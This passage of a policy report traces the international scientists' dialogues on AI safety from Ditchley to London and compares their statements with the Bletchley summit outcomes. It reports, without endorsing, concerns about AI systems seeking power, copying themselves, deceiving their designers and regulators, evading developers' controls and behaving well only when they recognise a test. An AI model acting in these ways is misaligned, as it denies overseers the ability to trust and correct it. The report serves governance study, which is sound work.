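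The confusion probably arose because there were two meetings. Forrest and Devlin had reported that Sunak would convene a small group on the second day while Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, led separate meetings of ministers. Countries agreed on 2 November to support a scientific report on frontier AI, and the British government listed China among them. Wu most likely joined Donelan's ministers while Sunak's group agreed on the testing plan without him. South Korea likewise invited China only to the ministerial meeting at the next summit, in Seoul, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. But Hall and Ray, in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, place Wu at closed-door meetings of "government leaders", so the matter isn't quite settled.

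It is unclear whether China rejected the testing plan or never had the chance to join. Reuters reported that China did not back it and that the ministry would not say why. If Britain excluded Wu from the talks, as it had planned, he may never have been offered the plan.

### The two texts compared

The table compares the Ditchley statement with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The last column covers the second day's outcomes, including the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which records ideas that people raised but did not agree on.

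| Issue | Ditchley statement | Bletchley Declaration | Other summit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of risk | AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Participants thought misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing" |
| Registration | Compulsory above a capability threshold, including for open models | Nothing | Several participants wanted voluntary commitments to become law "in due course" |
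| Audits | Compulsory, by independent third parties | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | Voluntary government-backed testing, without China |
| Red lines | Governments define them and shut down any system that crosses one | Nothing | Suggestions only, such as proof of safety before release |
| Spending | One third of AI research budgets on safety | No figure | Governments plan to invest "depending on their circumstances" |
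| Research network | A global network of safety research and governance institutions | An "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | A UK AI Safety Institute and a shared scientific report |

The two texts describe the severity of the risk in fairly similar terms, but the declaration's "catastrophic" could describe an attack that kills thousands, whereas the scientists' "existential" refers to the survival of humanity. Sunak had mentioned human extinction in his speech the week before, so the British government was willing to go further than the declaration that 28 countries could agree to sign.

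The governments did not agree to the scientists' demand for registration, and China was probably not the main obstacle. Concordia AI noted that China already had rules on registering algorithms and reviewing their security, though these did not focus on frontier risks. Britain's own position was a more obvious obstacle. Sunak thought it too early for Britain to legislate on AI, a view that Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023). Because Britain did not want binding rules at home, it was unlikely to press other governments to accept them.

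The testing plan was the closest the governments came to meeting the scientists' demand for audits. Sunak complained, much as the scientists did, that only the companies had been testing their own models. But the scientists wanted the law to require audits by outsiders, while the governments' plan relied on companies choosing to cooperate. The bigger problem, for an initiative built on agreement between Chinese and Western scientists, is that the plan covered no Chinese developer.

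The governments agreed nothing on red lines. The chair's summary records a suggestion that models might have to pass through "gates", with governments presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, which is close to what the scientists wanted. Someone also suggested an "infallible off-switch" for AI used in critical infrastructure, which is much narrower than shutting down every copy of a system wherever it runs. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits.

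The research network came closest to what the scientists wanted. But they had asked for institutions, while the governments promised to "support" a network that would include existing arrangements, a promise that a few more conferences could have met.

The Declaration's vagueness made it possible for rivals to sign. The countries wrote "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances". The Ditchley scientists didn't have to consult ministries or reconcile laws, so they could be much more specific, but they were also making promises that other people would have to keep.

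### Did Ditchley influence the summit?

The organisers wanted the Ditchley meeting to "inform intergovernmental processes", most obviously the summit. The statement was published too late to do that, so any influence would have come through private briefings. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that officials hoped to settle the Declaration's wording by 25 October, which left participants only five days for those briefings.

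A leaked draft of the Declaration gives some evidence of whether the scientists influenced it. Milligan and Deutsch, reporting for Bloomberg, saw a version dated 16 October, two days before the scientists met. It already warned of "catastrophic" harm, misuse and loss of human control, so none of these came from Ditchley. If the scientists had swayed officials, the final text should have moved closer to their statement, but the passages that Bloomberg printed moved slightly further from it.

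| Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" capabilities |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

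The most important change was to the passage on control. The draft described systems that might try to gain power, which is close to what the scientists feared. The final version could describe an ordinary engineering fault. It is not known which government asked for the softer wording, but the participants at Ditchley seem unlikely to have wanted it.

Bloomberg printed only extracts of the draft, so officials could have added the research network after hearing from the scientists. They could equally have taken the idea from elsewhere, since the European Commission was already pushing for international collaboration on frontier safety. The scientists may also have stopped governments from weakening the text further, which comparing drafts could not show.

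There is little direct evidence of briefings. The chair's summary mentions preparatory discussions hosted by the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association, but does not mention Ditchley. The list was not meant to be complete, but the claim that Ditchley helped to prepare the summit still rests largely on statements by the Ditchley Foundation's own trustees.

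The "more ambitious policies" in the chair's summary are better evidence that ideas like the scientists' reached the summit. Besides the "gates", participants discussed testing models early in training and forecasting their capabilities. The Ditchley statement had asked for proof of safety during training and for developers' predictions of how their systems would behave. But the summary does not attribute the suggestions to anyone, and many people held similar views. Anyone at Bletchley who knew of the one-third spending demand could easily have learned of it from the conveners' earlier letter, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Reuters reported on 24 October (Mukherjee, 2023, *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter*).

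The Chinese government may also have influenced the scientists. Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, and Drexel suspected that the Chinese scientists who co-wrote the October letter had cleared it with officials first. Drexel thought officials might have approved it because they were really concerned, or because talking about safety gave China time to catch up. Drexel was only guessing, and Wu's defence of open models suggests that the scientists were not repeating the government's position on everything.

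On this evidence, the Ditchley meeting did not noticeably change what governments agreed. It probably informed some of the people who went on to Bletchley, which is all the organisers had explicitly promised.

### The scientific report

Bengio is the clearest personal link between the two events. On 2 November Sunak announced that Bengio, who had convened the Ditchley meeting, would chair a "State of the Science" report on what frontier AI could do and what risks it posed. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments agreed summaries of climate research.

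The idea predated the Ditchley meeting. A document accompanying the draft Declaration had already proposed an expert panel, with members nominated by attending countries, to summarise existing research every year. The British government may have chosen Bengio partly because he had just spent three days with senior Chinese scientists, but his Turing Award and his seat on a United Nations scientific board would have been reason enough.

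The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) sets out a plan for Bengio to lead a group of academics in writing the report, with advice from a panel representing the countries at the summit and other partners. Britain would provide the staff, and the report would come out before the next summit. China was among the countries that agreed to support it, so its government had a formal part in this work but not in the testing plan.

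The report would make no policy recommendations. This made it easier for 29 countries and the European Union to support, but it also meant that Bengio could not use it to promote the registration scheme or red lines he had just signed up to at Ditchley. At most, it could give governments a common description of the dangers, which they might act on. It later became the International AI Safety Report.

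### Credit for bringing China in

Robert Trager, who directed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought the UK deserved "credit for bringing China to the Summit". In comments that Oxford collected afterwards, he argued that this had created a continuing forum for broad engagement instead of another G7. He also worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had sent people to both meetings. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, thought the Declaration's value might be largely symbolic but called China's inclusion perhaps the summit's biggest achievement. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

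Trager's contrast with the G7 fits the first day better than the second, when the testing group consisted of the G7 and a few friendly governments. He also said that governments had not agreed how to set international standards for advanced AI or who should oversee it, and he thought it unclear who would take on the work of reaching that agreement.

Drexel thought cooperation unlikely whatever Britain did. He told Henshall and Gordon that the United States had "declared something close to economic war on China" over chips, and that American diplomats complained that China used shared problems such as climate change in its wider rivalry with Washington. Trager replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while on bad terms. But both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop others from getting them. In 2023 China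 was still trying to catch up in AI, which made it harder for Washington to offer a bargain that Beijing would want.

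## What part did British researchers play when the talks moved to Beijing, Venice and Shanghai?

After Ditchley, the dialogues were held outside Britain for two and a half years. The next three meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and no British institution co-hosted any of them. Three academics from Oxford and Cambridge signed the statements. The best evidence that British research shaped what the scientists asked for is a trade proposal in the Beijing statement, because two of these academics had helped develop a very similar proposal the year before.

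### The Safe AI Forum

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk ran the later meetings through SAIF, the organisation they founded after Ditchley. Of the two, Heide had the British ties. According to SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a profile for a Singapore government conference on AI, he took a degree at the University of Warwick, worked on Chinese technology policy for two consultancies and a German think tank, and then joined the Centre for the Governance of AI. McGurk had led a Meta engineering team that worked on data transparency and academic partnerships, according to FAR AI's profile, *Conor McGurk*.

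SAIF is American. The Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charitable non-profits. FAR AI's pages give different dates for its independence. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* puts it in the second half of 2024, while *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, from May 2025, announced that the transfer had just finished. Both are probably right, because the grants suggest a gradual handover. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, lists two for 2024. The first, $580,000, went to FAR AI on SAIF's behalf, and the second, $500,000 for the dialogues, went to the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute, SAIF's formal name.

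SAIF's leaders say it takes no money from corporate AI labs, and the known grants are consistent with that. Tallinn's two grants and those from Good Ventures and Packard total about $2.7 million. Tallinn is the only identifiable donor from outside the United States. But the policy doesn't exclude money from AI companies' shareholders. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, also invested. A suspicious official in Beijing could cite those investments to question SAIF's independence, although both donors had funded AI safety work for years before Anthropic existed.

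### Who signed, and where they worked

IDAIS (2025), the organisers' record of the first four dialogues, names the signatories and gives most of their posts. Sorted by place of work, they look like this:

| Meeting | Date and place | SAIF's partners | Signatories | Working in China | Working in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | 18–20 October 2023, Ditchley Park | (SAIF did not yet run the series) | 19 | 4 | 4 |
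| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace hotel | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 24 | 13 | 2 |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | 15 | 2 |

The Venice list omits Ya-Qin Zhang, who convened the meeting, but other copies include him, so the true figures are probably 32 and 12. FAR AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), dates the start of the meeting a day later, to 6 September.

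British signatories made up about a fifth of the total at Ditchley and never more than a twelfth afterwards. This is partly because some later meetings were in China, where local scientists are easier to invite. But the Venice meeting, held in neither country, had the fewest British signatories.

### Beijing: five red lines

The move to China brought in Chinese companies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading developer of language models, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the Beijing statement. No one from a Western AI company signed it, and no one from Google DeepMind, the obvious British candidate, signed a statement at any of the first four dialogues.

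In Beijing the scientists proposed five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). At Ditchley they had asked governments to draw red lines without suggesting any.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | How much assistance is enough. Someone who approves a plan and presses a button has arguably assisted |
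| Power seeking | Take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | What counts as undue |
| Weapons | "Substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Whether the comparison is with a textbook, a search engine or last year's model |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Attacks in which a person directs the AI |
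| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators "consistently" about whether it might cross the other four lines | Occasional deception, and deception about anything else |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from having an ability, even if it never uses it. This is stricter than forbidding an action and lets a regulator step in before anyone gets hurt, but it is also much harder to comply with. A system needs largely the same skills to break into a network as to find and repair the network's weaknesses, so a developer can't easily remove one ability and keep the other.

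The scientists also filled some of the gaps they had left at Ditchley. They said governments should register training runs as well as finished models, above set thresholds of computation or capability, so that officials could learn about a powerful model before it existed. Developers would still carry the burden of proof, but the scientists now gave rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of acceptable proof. They repeated the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety.

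The signatories in Beijing retreated from the Ditchley demand that governments be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous system, including open models. They asked only for "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" and did not mention open source. This may be because several of the new signatories worked for organisations that release open models.

The most ambitious idea was to enforce a global standard through international audits of each country's regulations. A country that failed would lose access to global markets. The scientists thought this would effectively prevent anyone from building systems that crossed the lines. It would put real pressure on a country that depended on selling AI abroad, but the United States and China could put less pressure on each other, because American chatbots were already largely absent from the Chinese market. The threat would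 have to come from third countries that both want as customers, such as those in Europe or South-East Asia.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to "senior Chinese officials and CEOs", including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, according to FAR AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). FAR AI reported that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it did not name them or their ministries. It is easy for an official to express enthusiasm at a meeting with eminent guests, and without names, outsiders cannot check whether the officials later acted on it.

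### Venice: emergency preparedness and proof of safety

In Venice the scientists discussed how governments might enforce the Beijing red lines. They first asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI's capabilities. They then made three proposals, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

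The first was to prepare for emergencies. Each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its own territory, and together these authorities would write a global contingency plan. An international body would make sure every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance. The scientists did not say who would set up this body. Unlike most of their demands, emergency preparation would be useful even to governments that disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, just as countries with different views of nuclear power can all want to hear quickly about an accident.

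Under the second proposal, a "safety assurance framework", regulators would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would then need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument good enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and monitoring would continue after release. The scientists also proposed automated checks that would shut a model down safely if someone used it in conditions that its safety case didn't cover.

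They were inconsistent about how binding this should be. They wrote in one place that developers "must" show that systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines, and in another that states "could" require experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment. They wanted a safety case as well as testing because they accepted that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, but in 2024 nobody knew how to write a quantitative safety case for a frontier model.

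British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites, and extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. This precedent is not evidence that Britain influenced the text, because engineers in many countries use safety cases and the scientists mentioned only "other safety-critical engineering disciplines".

The third proposal dealt with verification, the biggest omission at Ditchley. Governments and philanthropists would pay for research into ways for one state to check another's claims about safety or large training runs without seeing its secrets. Possible methods included outside audits, software that keeps tamper-resistant records, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The scientists asked for funding equal to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending, which is vaguer than the one third they had asked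 for twice before.

Futurism, an American technology site, wrote that the scientists were clear about what to do but "relatively vague" about the exact risks. That is a fair criticism of the Venice text read alone, but the scientists had listed the dangers in Beijing six months earlier and referred readers to that list.

Policy experts joined the second part of the meeting, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed the statement. The organisers mention no Chinese or British officials, but the signatories included Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Because a serving official took part, the Venice meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

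### Shanghai: AI systems that deceive

The fourth dialogue ended the day before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, opened in the same city. SAIF's two partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Andrew Yao, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, attended but is not listed as a signatory, although two of its research scientists are. Two more signatories came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that advises on AI policy and helps set standards.

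In Beijing and Venice the scientists had described mostly future dangers. In Shanghai they stated that some existing systems were already both able and inclined to get round their developers' controls, and gave examples. They asked developers to give assurances of safety through testing, attempts by experts to make the system misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. NetEase, a Chinese news portal, reported that this included assessment by third parties. They asked countries to agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not depend on controls added later.

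Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that much of this echoed earlier statements, but that the heightened urgency was new. The emphasis on deception also creates a problem for the scientists' own programme. They had relied heavily on testing since Ditchley, but a system that recognises a test can pass by behaving well during it. If the Shanghai evidence is right, passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than the earlier statements assumed, and becomes weaker as systems get better at telling tests from real use. That is a strong reason to pursue safety by design, though in 2025 this was a research programme that regulators could not require.

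The red lines also changed. Most of the Beijing lines had concerned what AI systems were able to do. Concordia AI described the new ones as "behavioral", and the organisers called them limits on "actions AI must never take". Another country can verify an action more easily than an ability, but only after the action has happened.

As in Beijing, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives whom the organisers did not name. Concordia AI reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and two prominent Americans had a separate meeting with Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the party's 24-member Politburo. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology. The official summaries leave out which risks they discussed. Hinton was born in London but has worked in Canada for decades, and there is no record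 of anyone from a British university at either meeting.

Concordia AI also believed this was Hinton's first visit to China. If so, he can't have attended the Beijing talks in person sixteen months earlier, although the organisers list him as an attendee and he signed the statement. He may have joined by video.

### Trager, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative signed all three statements. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, signed in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme at Cambridge, signed in Shanghai. Ord is Australian and Ó hÉigeartaigh is Irish, but both work at British universities. All three work mainly on governance and catastrophic risk rather than machine learning, and they negotiated technical red lines alongside people who build AI systems.

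The organisers published no minutes, so there is little direct evidence of what each British researcher did. For Shanghai, they credited Trager with expertise on international cooperation, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua, the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador in London. Ord, who took part in the Beijing talks, told Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) that on safety and the red lines "there was remarkable agreement". He had already argued in a 2020 book that AI was the greatest threat to humanity's long-term survival, and most of the guests probably came because they were worried too, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese or Western scientists in general think. It is still interesting that they could agree on a list.

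The proposal to make market access depend on an audit is better evidence of influence. In August 2023 Trager, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which took civil aviation as one of its models. The paper proposed that an international body certify countries as meeting minimum standards, and that members refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Seven months later Trager signed a statement in Beijing that asked for almost the same thing. Other people had thought of using trade to enforce safety rules, and somebody else may have put the idea into the statement. But the two proposals match closely, even in auditing a country's rules rather than a company's product, and Trager was there to argue for the idea.

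The British researchers' institutions have no documented role in the three meetings beyond employing the people who attended. Oxford first appears as an organiser in 2026, when Trager's initiative co-hosted the London dialogue, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### Oxford's and Cambridge's own links with China

The universities did help organise talks outside the dialogues. During the Shanghai conference in July 2025, two Oxford research groups, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab, co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The other hosts were Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Tsinghua institutes, one of them run by Xue Lan. The subject follows closely from the thresholds and contingency plans in the Venice statement. The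 workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule, and Concordia AI's account gives the participants' regions and types of employer but none of the conclusions.

Some of the same donors fund both the dialogues and the British groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 for the Oxford Martin initiative in 2025 and $280,000 for Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme in 2024. It also recommended more than $2 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab over three years, most of it in 2026, when Moskovitz also contributed. Without this money, Britain would have fewer specialists able to attend such meetings. But if one or two donors lost interest, the American organiser and its British partners would all lose funding at the same time.

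Cambridge's link to the talks is mainly through Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the statements at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice. In 2020, three years before Ditchley, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh published a paper with three co-authors in *Philosophy & Technology* on cooperation over AI ethics between East Asia and the West. They argued that misunderstanding undermines trust more than people suppose, and real disagreement less, and that countries can agree on practical measures while holding different values. That is close to the theory behind Track II.

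In 2025 the two became co-chairs of the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, or AIR Net. They launched it at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which oversees the network and covers the countries in China's Belt and Road programme. AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) lists 30 expert members, 22 of whom work in mainland China or Hong Kong. The others include academics from Germany, Brazil and Russia. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the only person listed from a British university.

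AIR Net shares some members with IDAIS. Six of them, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, had signed the Shanghai statement a few months before AIR Net's launch. But AIR Net's launch statement is much milder than the Shanghai one. It describes researchers as scientific pioneers, guardians of ethics, participants in policymaking and guides for the public. It proposes no red lines, thresholds or audits, and does not mention loss of control. The network could reach researchers in countries that IDAIS has mostly ignored, and its stated purpose includes AI safety and risk.

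The network is also less neutral than its joint chairmanship might suggest. Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which says part of its job is to "amplify China's voice". That doesn't necessarily make Zeng's concern about AI less sincere, but a Cambridge academic is lending standing to a network within a Chinese-led organisation. Critics such as those who opposed China's invitation to Bletchley could easily attack this.

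### The Geneva company talks

British officials also knew about another private channel, as did the White House and Chinese officials, according to attendees who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The newspaper reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, including some from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation better known for its work in the Middle East, convened the talks.

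The account rests on unnamed participants, and knowing about a meeting does not mean that Britain paid for it, attended it or shaped its agenda. It does suggest that when the government was deciding whether to invite China to Bletchley, some officials already knew that leading Western developers and Chinese experts were willing to talk. Unlike the Ditchley meeting that same October, the Geneva group included people from companies that could change how they built their models without waiting for any government.

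## What did the scientists agree when the talks returned to Britain in April 2026?

The scientists agreed that AI was about to give criminals and terrorists some of the hacking abilities that only governments used to have, and that dangerous abilities in biology would follow. They met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 and signed a statement asking states to recognise a common threat. By late November, AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly in Britain, but its cyber security agency had not found that AI tools gave attackers new abilities.

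### Three days at the Royal Society

SAIF and Robert Trager's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the meeting, and all four conveners of the Ditchley meeting came. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the London statement in English and Chinese. The article came out on 27 May, more than five weeks after the meeting. In March, Fynn Heide had led a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua to talk about AI safety with Yao and others. That visit may have helped prepare for the London meeting, although Tsinghua describes it only as an academic exchange.

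The text of Tsinghua's two reports names only the four conveners as signatories and refers to "numerous other prominent AI researchers". It does not show how many signatories worked in Britain or whether anyone from an AI company signed. Whether company staff signed matters more, because companies would have to carry out much of what the scientists proposed. FAR AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Sam Bowman of Anthropic among the signatories of the earlier Venice statement.

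Tsinghua mentions no British minister, no Chinese diplomat and nobody from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier AI. It also mentions no session with officials, although the organisers had publicised one at each of the previous two meetings in China. Either there was no such session in London or the hosts kept it private. The Oxford initiative could have passed the statement to AISI informally, since the Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* counts people in senior roles there among the initiative's affiliates.

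Tsinghua does not explain why the organisers chose London. The simplest explanation is that the dialogues have alternated between Europe and China from the start, so after Shanghai it was Europe's turn. Oxford already had a research group that knew the Chinese participants and could host them.

### A lower floor and a higher ceiling

The scientists argued that AI strengthens malicious people in two ways. It lets people do harm with less skill and money than before, and it lets the most capable attackers do more harm than anyone could before. NTI's *Statement on biosecurity risks* had already made the second argument about biology, warning that AI tools might help people design pathogens worse than any found in nature.

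If AI makes it easier for beginners to cause harm, the danger comes from a very large number of people, and it helps to restrict who can use the strongest systems. Restricting access is less effective if AI lets experts cause greater harm, because those few experts may also have the best claim to be trusted users. The scientists therefore wanted governments to measure how much AI helps both groups, though most of their proposals are better suited to the risk from beginners.

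Their strongest evidence was on hacking. They wrote that frontier systems could finish coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and could find weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. They said that in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to beating them on open-ended biology questions and laboratory troubleshooting. Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it, and the scientists claimed only that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with "some steps". They gave a timeframe of one year for cyberattacks, but said only that dangerous biological abilities would come "in the near future".

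The focus on non-state actors made agreement easier, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants a terrorist group to have these abilities. Another Track II dialogue had used the same approach two months earlier. Its *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), from NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), calls for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology.

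It also left out hostile states, the attackers that Britain worries about most. Richard Horne, who runs the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in June that hostile states were behind three-quarters of cyberattacks on the country's critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns*). He counted 200 such attacks in five months, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). Even complete success would therefore leave most of Britain's present problem unsolved, though the scientists could fairly reply that states already had these abilities and that AI is changing who else gets them.

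### What counts as a non-state actor

The English and Chinese texts define "non-state actors" differently. In the English text, they "include individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities". In the Chinese text, they are groups or individuals "not authorised by a government" (未经政府授权), whatever their motive.

The difference affects criminals who work for a government. A gang that hacks on contract for an intelligence service is still a criminal group, so the English definition covers it. The Chinese definition arguably doesn't, because a government has authorised the hacking. Such cases aren't rare. A July white paper from the Paris Peace Forum (2026) described both criminals and "state-affiliated" groups trying to use AI models in their attacks. The difference could come from a translator tidying the footnote, but two governments that accused each other of sheltering hackers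 would soon notice it.

The two texts also give different figures for what is at stake. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives (数千亿美元, 数千万条生命). The difference is almost certainly a mistake. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, not thousands, which makes such slips common in translation.

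The English and Chinese texts also differ in a way that affects the forecast. The English describes attackers with "minimal capacity", while the Chinese describes attackers with "extremely limited resources" (资源极为有限). A brilliant student with a laptop would fit only the Chinese description, and a rich gang with no programmers would fit only the English one.

### Testing and access

The most important proposal on cyberattacks was compulsory testing before release. Governments and developers would set thresholds for hacking ability. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to test it and delay its release while others assessed the danger and fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. The scientists wanted the rules "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". This goes further than the voluntary testing plan that governments agreed at Bletchley without China.

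The scientists did not say who would sign the compact. It could be a treaty between states, or a contract between one government and the developers in its own country. The Chinese term, 法律契约, is just as ambiguous. A national arrangement would be much easier to reach but much less useful. If only the United States had one, a Chinese developer could still release an open model that criminals in the United States could download. The same would be true in reverse.

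The scientists said that delay mattered most for open models, since nobody can recall them. In the cyber half of the statement, they proposed little else for these models. Their other main safeguard was access control, such as checking the identity of anyone who wants to use the most dangerous hacking abilities. Access control works only while the developer runs the model on its own servers.

Access control would also help defenders. Developers would give "validated defenders", presumably people such as the engineers who protect a power grid, early use of a new model so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. This is sensible within one country, but the scientists did not discuss whether an American company should give a Chinese grid operator the same head start, or who would validate a defender in a rival country. Chinese and American hospitals run much of the same software,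 so each country has some interest in the other fixing its weaknesses, but few governments would put that interest ahead of their fear of arming a rival.

### National tests and shared warnings

The scientists agreed that leading AI countries should each develop their own capacity to test frontier models for hacking ability. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination, along with other jurisdictions strong in AI "development, deployment, and evaluation". Britain qualifies most clearly on evaluation, because of AISI. The Chinese text describes the testing capacity as 自主, which is closer to "independent" than "domestic" and is a common word in China's policy of technological self-reliance.

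National testing avoids the hardest diplomatic problem because no country has to show its models to another, but each side must trust the other's results. In Venice the scientists had asked for research into ways of checking such claims, but they did not repeat the request in London.

The scientists called for governments and companies to share signs of AI-enabled attacks, and described arrangements between the leading AI jurisdictions as "essential". They also welcomed cooperation between developers and Interpol, the international police organisation. Sharing signs of attacks is harder for rivals than for allies, since a warning can reveal how an intelligence agency detected the attack. The officials who issued a joint warning about AI and hacking on 22 June were from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Reuters'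 *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026).

Any country could start on the remaining cyber proposals alone, without having to trust its rivals. Governments would protect critical infrastructure, pay to replace old software and use AI for defence. These measures would help against hostile states as well as criminals.

### Screening DNA orders

In biology, the scientists asked for "comprehensive and mandatory" screening of synthetic DNA and similar material as an immediate priority. Laboratories order this material from specialist suppliers, who would check each order for dangerous sequences before filling it. Governments would have to coordinate, because otherwise a malicious buyer could order from a country with no rules. This may be the easiest of the London proposals for China and the West to carry out together, because it doesn't require anyone to open an AI model to a foreign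 inspector.

The scientists recommended removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data of open models. They admitted that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge. For models that stay on developers' own servers, the scientists wanted stronger refusals, identity checks and monitoring. They also wanted only vetted researchers to have access to the most dangerous abilities and datasets until wider defences matured.

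The scientists also suggested tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which set laboratory precautions according to how dangerous the microbes are. The authorities would get early access to the riskiest systems, so that developers did not make the most important judgements alone. The scientists left it to others to decide which systems belonged in which tier.

They ended with an argument aimed at people who mainly want AI to succeed. The Chernobyl disaster, they wrote, still hurts civilian nuclear power even though modern reactors are far safer, and an AI catastrophe could destroy public trust in the same way. This argument should appeal to companies and to a Chinese government that wants AI throughout its economy, because it doesn't depend on any claim about human extinction.

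### How the emphasis changed after Ditchley

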